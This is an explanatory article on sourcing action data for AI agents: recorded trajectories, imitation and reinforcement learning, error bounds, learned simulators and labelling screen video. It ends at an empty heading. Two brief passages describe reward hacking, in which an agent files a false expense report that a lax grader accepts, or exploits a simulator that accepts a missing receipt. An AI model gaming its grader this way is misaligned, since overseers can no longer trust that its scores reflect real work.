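# Where training data for AI agents can come from: simulation or existing records

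## What action data is and why its supply is in question

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by acting repeatedly in some setting, such as a web browser, a code repository or a robot's surroundings, and observing what happens after each action. Most current software agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue any text it is given. Text covers much of human knowledge but seldom shows anyone operating a computer or a machine, so developers also train agents on action data, which are records of what an agent observed, what it did and what followed. The internet holds far less action data than text. Researchers disagree about how much of it agents need, and about whether simulation can supply it or it must come from existing records of what people have done.

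### One trajectory, step by step

*Computer Use Survey*, a review of agents that operate computers, describes a cycle in which the model receives a representation of the screen and decides on an action, and a program carries that action out. The representation may be a screenshot, the code of a web page, or a list of labelled buttons and fields. The action may be a click at a pair of coordinates, a click on a numbered element, or typing. The cycle repeats until the agent decides it has finished.

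A trajectory is the complete sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. In the invented example below, an employee has asked an agent to file an expense report for a 42-euro taxi ride.

| Step | Observation | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page of the expense system | Click "New report" | An empty form opens |
| 2 | Form with fields for date, amount and receipt | Type "3 March" in the date field | The field turns red and asks for DD/MM/YYYY |
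| 3 | Form with the error message | Replace the entry with "03/03/2026" | The error disappears |
| 4 | Form with a valid date | Type "42.00" in the amount field | The amount appears |
| 5 | Form with date and amount | Click "Submit" | A message says that the receipt is missing |
| 6 | Form with the message | Attach the file "taxi.pdf" | The file name appears |
| 7 | Complete form | Click "Submit" | A confirmation page opens |

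Each result is also the next observation, so a stored trajectory only has to alternate between what the agent saw and what it did. Real records are terser. *Guides That Cause Actions* (2026) uses trajectories from WebArena, a set of practice websites for agents. In one trajectory, the agent has to find a shop's best-selling product of 2022. One step consists of a click on element 68, at pixel position (714, 442), and a sentence of guidance about opening the bestsellers report. In another step, the agent types "01/01/22" into a date field.

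*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the history, hₜ, as everything the agent has seen and done up to step t. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action from that history, written as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of taking action aₜ given hₜ. In an LLM agent, the policy is the trained model itself. For software work, *daVinci-Dev* (2026) defines a trajectory as a problem description, the starting state of the code, the sequence of actions and observations, and a final mark of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

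### What ordinary records leave out

If the company archives the expense report, the archive will hold a date, an amount and a receipt, but none of the seven steps. Most of what people put on the web is also a finished product, without the clicks, failed attempts and corrections.

Software is a favourable case because programmers keep detailed histories of their changes, but even these histories leave out much of how the work was done. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a shared code base, usually with a description and some discussion. *daVinci-Dev* points out that it shows which files a programmer changed, but not how they found those files, what they read before editing, or how failing tests shaped later revisions. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA report that the text collections used for pretraining,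 the first and largest stage of training, contain almost no agent interactions. They add that pull requests lack the responses of the environment, which is the software or physical setting that receives an agent's actions and returns their results.

That team also measured whether the missing part matters. They gave one model an additional 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of training between pretraining and the final stage. One version trained only on natural software data such as repositories and pull requests, and another on a blend that also included a small share of agent trajectories. After identical final training, the model without the additional stage solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 60.5% for the version with natural data alone and 63.5% for the version with trajectories. The trajectories therefore accounted for most of the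 gain. The comparison somewhat favors them, since they resemble both the final training data and the test more closely than a repository does. The team still uses mostly natural data in their recipe because it helps with skills such as tracking the state of a file through many edits.

Office work leaves less of a record than programming does. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *ScaleCUA* that computer-use trajectories are scarce, expensive to collect and annotate, and not naturally archived online. They also go out of date when a program changes its layout. The *ScaleCUA* dataset has 19,000 trajectories averaging nine steps each, and the other trajectory datasets in the paper's comparison table have from about 1,000 to 22,000. These datasets are small partly because annotation is laborious. According to *Computer Use Survey*, researchers, usually graduate students, often do it themselves.

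Machine-generated data has grown much faster. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports 203,238 trajectories from as many websites, all produced by agents that proposed and attempted tasks without human supervision. About 30% of the steps, roughly 600,000, passed the quality filters. The shortage is therefore mainly of recorded human action, while it remains unclear how much agents can learn from machine-generated data.

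A count of trajectories also doesn't show how they differ in content. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that a dataset with only successful paths lacks the branches that show tool misuse and recovery from it, which may be the most informative part. Human data has the same gap. *TEC* (2026), a collection of people's trial and error on web problems, notes that earlier web benchmarks support only one attempt per task, while search logs contain many queries and clicks but are not divided into attempts or labeled by whether each attempt was correct. A cleaned-up version of the expense report would drop steps 2 and 5, which are the only evidence of what to do when a field turns red.

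### Two ways to learn from action, and what each one needs

Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded trajectories. At every step the policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training raises the probability of the recorded one by maximising the sum of log π(aₜ | hₜ) over all recorded steps. Singhal and colleagues apply this only to the agent's own turns, because also training the model to predict its tools' replies made the final results worse.

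Training an agent by imitation requires recorded actions matched to what the agent or person saw at the time, but no score or working software. A plain screen video is not enough because it shows the cursor moving and letters appearing but doesn't record the clicks and key presses, so a person or program has to infer them. Imitation also limits the agent to what its training data covers, according to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), because the agent cannot find out what its own different choices would have led to.

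Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on its own attempts, or rollouts, and favours those that score well. Li and colleagues state the goal as the largest expected sum of rewards, in which a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value, with γ at least 0 and below 1. RL has different requirements:

- an environment that responds to whatever the agent does;
- a supply of tasks;
- a grader, meaning a test, program or model that scores each attempt.

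In Group Relative Policy Optimization, one of the RL methods that Li and colleagues explain, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt receives an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if the agent tries the expense report eight times and succeeds twice, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of RL can improve it, which is one reason to begin with imitation. *daVinci-Dev* calls imitation on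 selected trajectories followed by RL the dominant approach for coding agents.

Outside programming and mathematics, the grader is often the hardest of the three to obtain. *Echo* (2026) observes that agents already working for users gather vast amounts of experience, but that no automatic mechanism shows whether the result met the user's real objective. An expense system, for example, will accept a wrong amount. If the grader only checks for the confirmation page, the agent can earn full marks with a false report. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* proposes having the agent try its own actions and train on the states that follow, without any reward. This method doesn't need a grader, but it still needs an environment.

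### Where the data can come from

Existing records are data people have generated for other purposes, such as code histories, tutorials, logs and screen videos. They reflect real work and exist in large amounts. Besides having the omissions described above, they show only what followed the action someone took, not what would have followed a different one. Cleaning the data cannot remove this limit.

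A programmed environment runs as code. It may be real software, a copy of it, or a world generated from rules. Developers often prefer a copy because, as Li and colleagues explain, practice in the real world is costly, risks harm, raises privacy problems and is hard to repeat under the same conditions. But copies built by hand take a lot of work and cover a limited range of situations.

A learned simulator replaces an environment's code with a model trained or prompted to predict what the environment would return. The model might produce the next screen as an image, describe it in words, or represent it only in its internal numbers. In principle, it can imitate software that nobody has rebuilt. Li and colleagues consider programmed environments more reliable but learned ones more scalable.

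Developers can also make new recordings of people at work. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in April that Meta was installing software on the computers of its US staff to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. By September, the company had suspended the programme after workers protested and an internal leak exposed the collected information, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026). Roytburg also mentions reports that OpenAI was asking contractors for presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. Those files are finished products of real work, but they don't record the steps taken to make them.

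Simulation and existing records are not exclusive choices, because each can supply material for the other. *daVinci-Dev* describes two kinds of data made from the same pull requests. For the larger set, of 68.6 billion tokens, the team rearranged each pull request to resemble a working session, with the relevant files first, then the programmer's edits in their original order, and summaries by a language model in between. For the smaller set, of 3.1 billion tokens, they rebuilt the software so that it would run, let an agent attempt the task, and saved the output of the tools and tests. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar conversion for RL, in which each pull request becomes a problem statement, a runnable environment and a set of tests that grade the result.

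A developer may also train a simulator on recorded trajectories, and any rollout becomes a record once someone saves it. Another model can then learn to imitate that record, which is called distillation if a stronger model produced it. It therefore helps to ask where the information in any dataset first came from. In the smaller *daVinci-Dev* set, the problems and tests came from programmers, the responses from running code, and the decisions from an existing model.

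### Three questions, and three positions on them

The dispute involves three separate questions: how much action data an agent needs to reach a given level of skill, which source can provide it, and what the answers imply for predicting AI progress. If agents needed long recordings of people in every occupation, the pace of recording would limit progress. If they could practise in simulation, progress would be limited more by computing power, the effort of building environments and the quality of graders.

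The podcaster Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that no adequate corpus exists for computer use. Standard Intelligence argues in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* that millions of hours of screen video already provide one, because a model can infer the actions taken in the video.

A third view is that agents can generate the data themselves. Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to take it beyond human ability in many important fields. They expect the human data that can still improve a strong agent to run out soon. They think synthetic data from a fixed procedure won't solve this, because the agent outgrows the procedure. The data has to improve as the agent does, which happens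 when the agent generates it by interacting with its environment.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. This is strong evidence of what experience can do in a programmed environment with an exact grader, but weaker evidence for the expense report, where nothing checks the result so strictly.

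Silver and Sutton acknowledge this difficulty, writing that earlier RL systems mastered board and video games, which have precise rewards, but did not make the leap to open-ended problems. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions instead of relying on a person's judgment of those actions in advance. A language tutor might learn from its student's exam results, and a fitness assistant from its user's heart rate and sleep. User feedback would adjust which measurements count, so a small amount of human data could guide a lot of independent learning. This proposal only partly answers *Echo*, because exam results arrive months after the lesson and someone still has to choose measurements that capture what the user wants.

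Both men have since founded companies around the idea. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sequoia has also invested in Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia's Huang and Lin, describes the company's aim as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. AlphaProof did not go that far, since it started with 100,000 human proofs.

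## What theory says recorded and simulated experience can teach

An agent trained by imitation sometimes picks a wrong action, and a simulator used for practice sometimes returns a wrong response. Either error can affect every later step, so accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Mathematical results going back to 2002 show how much these errors can hurt performance and when their effect stays small.

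### How small imitation errors compound

Suppose an agent has learned to file expense reports from recordings of employees, and it picks a different action from theirs in 1% of the situations they met. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such an agent can average far more than the 0.5 mistakes this rate would suggest over a 50-step task, because its own actions determine what it sees next. After one wrong click, it may land on a page that no recording contains, and its training doesn't guarantee what it will do there.

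Let T be the number of steps in the task, and ε the probability of a mistake per step, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in the same situations as the expert, so the probability that it makes a first mistake somewhere is at most T × ε. That mistake can at worst spoil all T steps. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

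J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With an error rate of 1%, the bound allows one extra costly step in a task of 10 steps and 25 in a task of 50. At 100 steps it allows 100, so it no longer guarantees anything. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, so on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length. Mistakes do less damage in many tasks, because a person or an agent can often go back a page and try again.

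More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and his co-authors trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game from a human driver's laps. The kart kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A program trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before it reached one and the data had no example of getting free.

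Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's trajectories.
2. Let the policy act, and store the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

After 15 rounds, each with one lap of about 1,000 data points, the kart no longer fell off. The benefit was smaller where the learner's errors had little effect on what it saw next. On a task of reading handwritten words letter by letter, ordinary imitation got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%.

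DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε′, plus a constant that does not depend on T. ε′ is the lowest error rate that any available policy achieves on the situations the learner encountered, and u is the most that a single wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But u can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible, and the advantage over ordinary imitation then disappears.

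The method also needs data that no archive contains, because the expert has to respond to situations the learner created. This requires an environment and an available person. A stronger model can replace the person, but the method then becomes distillation.

### When recordings alone are enough

The two factors of T in the bound depend on separate assumptions, and neither always holds. The first assumption is that a single mistake can add as much as T to the total loss. If the grader only marks the whole task as passed or failed, a mistake adds at most 1, and the bound falls from T²ε to Tε.

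The other assumption is that ε stays the same as tasks get longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from. Suppose the learner has K candidate policies, one of which always acts as the expert does, and selects one that agrees with the expert at every step of n complete demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction ρ of tasks passes this test with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities over all K candidates shows that, with 95% confidence, the selected policy departs from the expert in at most ln(20K)/n of tasks. For a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 1.7%, whether the tasks have 10 steps or 1,000. The bound for pass-or-fail tasks therefore doesn't depend on their length. If each step has its own penalty, the bound on the total penalty grows in proportion to T instead of T².

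This argument has demanding conditions. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, and the set of candidate policies must include one that matches the expert and must not grow as tasks get longer. The kart's controller probably couldn't match its expert, since it computed the steering as a weighted sum of colour values from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Large neural networks can represent far more complicated behaviour, so compounding error is a weaker objection to current agents than the 2010 bound suggests. The learner must also see everything the expert acted on, and more computing power can't make up for missing information.

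### Causes that the recording hides

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings that leave out the tip learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time. It also learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

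When this model has to act, it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then predicts that box 1 is certain to contain the prize, because the opened box always did in its data. The correct probability is still one half. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the expert knew where the prize was, but the model chose at random. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. In their solution, the model treats its own past actions as interventions, so it updates on what happened after an action but never on having taken it. Doing this correctly requires knowing which variables cause which.

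Office recordings probably have many such gaps. An employee may choose a cost centre because a manager named it on the phone, but the screen recording shows only the choice. An agent that imitates the recording will pick a plausible cost centre and carry on as if it had a reason. According to Ortega and colleagues, this problem goes away when the agent's observations reveal the hidden fact, as when its instructions name the cost centre.

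An imitator can also learn the wrong cause when nothing is hidden from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better.

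Their experiments showed the same effect in simple control tasks and video games. When they added the previous action to what the imitator saw, it needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or failed completely. They also cite results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game, which compare policies with and without a history of the car's positions:

| | With history | Without history |
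|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history predicted the recorded driver's actions better but drove worse, so a developer who tested only on recordings would have chosen it by mistake.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by trying policies in the environment or by asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree. Both options require more than the original recordings. Other methods use additional knowledge instead. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) handles the common case in which an imitator repeats the previous action. It needs no access to the environment because its designers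 know in advance which input is misleading. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human was looking, which few existing archives contain. Graders can also learn the wrong causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models trained on human preferences did so even with large numbers of comparisons.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent can learn more than correlations from recordings, because recordings can also teach it how to experiment. Suppose each recording shows an expert who changes every variable in an unfamiliar system, observes the effects, and then uses what they learned to reach a goal. An agent can copy the experiments directly. Once it has done so in a new system, it has all the information it needs to choose well.

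The team tested this with systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the agent had to maximize E. An agent trained purely by imitation still came close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when that combination had not appeared in training. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could apply such strategies after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

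This result is good evidence against the claim that passive data can teach nothing about causes, but the agent had unlimited demonstrations from a near-optimal expert and had to be able to intervene at test time. It learned a procedure from the recordings, then used that procedure to get the facts about each new system from the system itself. Recordings of office work will teach this procedure only if they include the trial and error.

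### The simulation lemma

For practice in a simulator, the counterpart of the T²ε bound is the simulation lemma, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. It compares a real environment with a simulated one. Both have the same states (a state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next), the same actions, and the same discount factor γ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The simulator can be wrong in two ways:

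- εᵣ is the largest difference between the real and the simulated reward, for any action in any state.
- εₚ is the largest total variation distance between the real and the simulated probabilities of the next state, again for any action in any state. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

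Let V(s) be the expected discounted sum of rewards that a policy collects from state s in the real environment, and V̂(s) the same quantity in the simulator. For every policy and every state, the lemma states that

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γεₚ/(1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, except that they use the full sum of absolute differences, which is twice εₚ. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, and also the largest possible value of V. It is squared because, as with T in the imitation bound, an error can occur at any step and can change everything after it.

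With γ = 0.98, so that about 50 steps matter, and a next-state error of 1%, the lemma allows the simulated value to be off by 24.5 out of a possible 50. With γ = 0.995, or about 200 steps, it allows an error of 398 out of a possible 200, which is meaningless. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% of the total probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They keep track of what is still correct and obtain the smallest possible bound:

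|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − εᵣ)/(1 − γ(1 − εₚ))

In the two examples, this gives 16.4 out of 50 and 133 out of 200. The second is still two thirds of the maximum. In a simple worst case that reaches the bound, the real environment keeps the agent in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the simulator has a small chance at each step of moving it permanently to a state that gives no reward.

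The longer a rollout, the less likely a simulator is to get every step right. If it is right on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting all of a 50-step rollout right, and about a 13% chance for 200 steps.

| Steps simulated correctly | 7-step rollout entirely correct | 50-step rollout | 200-step rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 8% | under 0.01% |
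| 99% | 93% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The 99% simulator would be safe for the seven-step expense report but not for a day's work in the same system. Real errors are seldom independent. If they cluster in a few unusual situations, more rollouts are entirely correct than the table shows, but the agent consistently trains on wrong simulator output in those situations. When a simulator reads its own earlier output, one mistake can also make later ones more likely.

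### DreamGym's guarantee

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, apply this kind of reasoning to language-model agents. In their system, DreamGym, a language model replaces the environment. It reads the task, the history and some similar past examples, reasons about the agent's latest action, and writes the next state and the reward. A web page becomes a short text list of its elements. The theorem in the paper's appendix gives a minimum for how much an agent improves in the real environment after an update in the simulator:

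real gain ≥ G − 4γVₘₐₓδ/(1 − γ)² − 2[εᵣ/(1 − γ) + 2γRₘₐₓεₚ/(1 − γ)²]

G, the estimated gain inside the simulator, is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the simulated states that the old policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward for one step, and Vₘₐₓ is Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). The middle term penalizes changing the policy too much at once. In that term, δ limits the change in every state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). The last term comes from the simulation lemma. It includes the simulator's error twice because the simulator may underestimate the old policy's value and overestimate the new one's.

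If G exceeds both penalties, the agent is guaranteed to improve in the real environment. This guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The errors εᵣ and εₚ are worst cases over all states and actions, including states that no recording covers. The limit δ must also hold in every state, but the RL methods in the paper only encourage this through a penalty. And the theorem compares the simulator with a version of the real environment already reduced to the same short text, so it doesn't cover anything lost in the reduction.

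At realistic values, the theorem is far from a practical assurance. With γ = 0.98, a maximum reward of 1, a perfect grader and a next-state error of 1%, the simulator penalty is 98, although no policy can earn more than 50. Bringing that penalty below 5 would require an error of about one step in 2,000, and bringing the other penalty below 5 would require a δ of about 0.00001. The bound is partly loose because DreamGym's proof weights the next-state error twice as heavily as the lemma above, but halving the simulator penalty would still leave it at 49.

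Chen and colleagues write that both errors can become very small with little training data, but the appendix contains no measurement of either. They also argue that the simulator need not copy the original environment in detail. However, they measure error by total variation, under which a simulated page with the same meaning as the real one but different wording counts as a completely different state. Luo and colleagues mention the Wasserstein distance as an alternative that can reflect how similar two non-overlapping distributions are. A theorem based on such a measure would fit Chen and colleagues' argument better.

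### Why an imperfect simulator can still be useful

Agents may still improve when a bound does not guarantee it. DreamGym's agents improved on real benchmarks, and an inaccurate simulator might produce that result for several reasons.

An agent needs to know which action is better, and this often takes less precision than predicting the reward of each action. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses an agent that simulates each of its options for H steps and takes the one with the best result. If the simulator has an error of ε per step, the grader is accurate, and final scores lie between 0 and 1, the estimate for each option is off by at most Hε. The agent still picks the best option if that option leads the next best by more than 2Hε. For example, if one plan succeeds 80% of the time and the other 30%, a simulator with a 1% error per step will always rank them correctly for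 up to 24 steps. A model that predicts the final reward directly avoids the factor H, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that this prediction is accurate for a long task.

Some errors also cancel out. Group Relative Policy Optimization, described in the previous section, subtracts the group's average from every score, so if a simulated grader scores every attempt too high by the same amount, the error has no effect on training. The harmful errors are those that favour some actions over others.

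Developers can also keep simulated rollouts short. Luo and colleagues report that some researchers run the simulator for fewer than ten steps at a time because errors compound. Another method predicts several steps at once so that the simulator doesn't have to build on its own output, but predicting that far ahead is harder.

However, training searches for whatever scores well in the simulator. If a simulated expense system accepts a report without a receipt, an agent that tries enough variations will discover this and rely on it. A second version of the simulation lemma, in the survey by Luo and colleagues, describes this danger more precisely. It replaces the simulator's worst-case error with its average error on its training data, which developers can measure, but adds a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the one that collected the data. A simulator can therefore look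 accurate at the start of training and become unreliable as the agent learns to do new things.

### Where a simulator's information comes from

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games. It started with random moves, played against itself, and went on to beat the strongest existing programs. Its designers gave it the rules, which determine exactly what position follows each move and who has won at the end. In the lemma's notation, εᵣ and εₚ are both zero, so its simulated games followed the rules of the real game exactly, however many it played.

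The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody can tell how to play well just by reading them. AlphaZero used computing power to play millions of games, which taught it what the rules imply but added no new facts about Go. It also helped that AlphaZero could play against a copy of itself, since the rules alone define winning. The formal system in which AlphaProof proves theorems has equally exact rules. The laws of mechanics provide much of what is needed to simulate a walking robot, but friction and soft contact make handling objects harder to simulate.

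No such page exists for an expense system, whose behaviour depends on code, company policy and the accounting department's habits. The people who wrote or copied the software supply part of this information to a programmed environment, while a learned simulator has to get it from data. For the version of DreamGym that imitates WebArena's practice websites, the team collected 4,800 trajectories, made up of successful ones from leading agents on a public leaderboard and runs by a strong agent and by a policy that acted at random. Another language model then wrote an explanation of each transition. The team trained the simulator on the result, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that already had a good deal of general knowledge about websites from its pretraining.

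Everything such a simulator can teach about the real sites comes from those trajectories, the models' pretraining and the designers' instructions. The simulated rollouts depend only on the simulator, the agent's actions and chance. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, they cannot contain more information about the real sites than went into making them. If no trajectory or text showed what happens when someone submits an expired receipt, the simulator will still return a guess, and running more rollouts won't make that guess more accurate.

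A learned simulator can still get more out of records than imitation does. One recording may show an employee correcting a date, and another may show a colleague attaching a missing receipt. An agent that imitates these recordings has no example of the two problems together. A simulator that has learned from both recordings can present both problems in one rollout, so the agent can practise a sequence that nobody recorded. Luo and colleagues point out that a model of the environment is separate from the policy that collected the data, so it can also evaluate other policies. Choosing between a learned simulator and data extracted from records is therefore partly a choice about how to use the same records.

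New facts have to come from contact with the real environment. R-MAX, an older algorithm that the survey describes, seeks them out by assuming that any action it has not tried often enough in a given state earns the maximum reward, which leads the agent to try it. The number of real episodes needed for an accurate simulator grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That is feasible for a small grid world, but not for the web if each page counts as a separate state. A language model can need far fewer episodes, to the extent that unfamiliar software behaves like software it has already read about.

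## Experiments that extract actions from existing recordings

For about two decades, people have been publishing recordings of their screens, including software tutorials, programming sessions and video games. These recordings show real programs responding to real users, but they lack the record of key presses and clicks that an agent needs to learn by imitation. Since 2022, several teams have trained models to infer these missing inputs, and then trained agents on the labeled recordings.

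### How video becomes action data

The standard method has four steps:

1. Record a small set with the true inputs. People use a computer while a program stores the screen together with every key press, click and mouse movement.
2. Train an inverse dynamics model on these recordings. This is a model that infers an action from what the screen showed before and after it.
3. Run this model, the labeller, on a much larger set of ordinary videos, and store its best guess for each moment as if it were a recorded input.
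4. Train the policy on the labelled videos by imitation.

If o₁ to o_T are the frames of a clip, the labeller estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), the probability of an action at time t given the whole clip. The policy estimates π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), because an agent has to act without seeing later frames. Suppose one frame of the expense report shows an empty amount field, and the next shows "42.00" in it. The labeller can infer from these two frames that the person typed 42.00. The policy has to predict the number before it appears, so it needs information about the taxi fare.

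### Video PreTraining

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first applied this method on a large scale in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Their team at OpenAI chose Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Contractors played for 1,962 hours while a program logged their inputs. The team also found about 270,000 hours of video of other people playing online, and kept about 70,000 after removing segments with logos, face cameras or different game modes. On contractor recordings held back for testing, the labeller got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements.

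The policy trained on these labels could chop down trees and swim. In an hour of play, it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches needed to make most tools, while the contractors made 5.44. After further training to imitate contractors building houses, it learned to make wooden and stone tools.

The team then used RL to teach a smaller version of the policy to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item needed along the way. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes. A policy that started from random actions earned almost nothing in this training, because collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. The best policy first learned from all the videos, then from videos of the early game, and finally from about 1.3 million RL episodes:

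| Item obtained | Agent | Human players with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Imitating the recorded videos made the agent competent enough to earn some rewards. Practicing in the game then took it much further.

The labeller needed far less data than the policy. Training the labeller on more contractor data improved the resulting policies up to about 100 hours, but hardly at all after that. Baker and colleagues put the cost of enough contractor data at about $2,000. Policies began to make crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of play, and made stone tools only with the full 70,000 hours, after the additional training on house building. The comparison with the 70,000-hour policy exaggerates the effect of data, because that policy also had about seven times as many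 parameters as the others.

### Why labelling is easier than acting

Baker and colleagues found that the labeller used data about 100 times more efficiently than a policy trained by imitation on the same recordings. They attribute this to the labeller's access to later frames. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these frames using a labeller for many video games. In six games, the labeller's accuracy on key presses rose from 39% without later frames to 73% with frames from the next tenth of a second. The correlation between predicted and true horizontal mouse movements rose from 0.11 to 0.80.

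Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, give two more general reasons. One is that the rule a labeller has to learn is often simpler than the one a policy has to learn. If a character in a maze has moved one square to the right, the action was "right", whatever the maze or the destination. A policy has to know the way through that particular maze. In their experiments, a linear model became a perfect labeller with enough examples, but a linear policy never learned to act perfectly.

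The other reason is that experts may act differently in the same situation. If a character has to cross an open grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving right and moving down are equally good. An imitator therefore needs many examples to estimate how often experts make each move from a given square. The labeller can still identify every move because it also has the next state. Knowing the next state s′ never increases the average uncertainty, measured by entropy H, about the action a taken in state s, so H(a | s, s′) ≤ H(a | s).

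Morin and colleagues also prove that a good labeller leads to a good policy:

average KL(π\* ‖ π̂) ≤ average KL(h\* ‖ ĥ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The left side is the difference between the expert π\* and the policy π̂ learned from labelled video. The right side is the difference between an ideal labeller h\* and the trained one ĥ. The proof assumes unlimited video from the same experts who made the labelled recordings, and a policy that learns the labels perfectly. Neither assumption holds when contractors make the labelled recordings and the video comes from YouTube, where the people, programs and screen layouts differ.

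The advantage also depends on the environment. In tests on 16 simple video games, policies trained on labelled video did far better than ordinary imitation in nine games and slightly better or no better in the other seven. The average gain was larger in games where the character moves only when the player acts than in games with momentum, gravity or moving platforms. Office software has similar complications, because pages load and notifications appear without user input.

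### Actions that leave little trace

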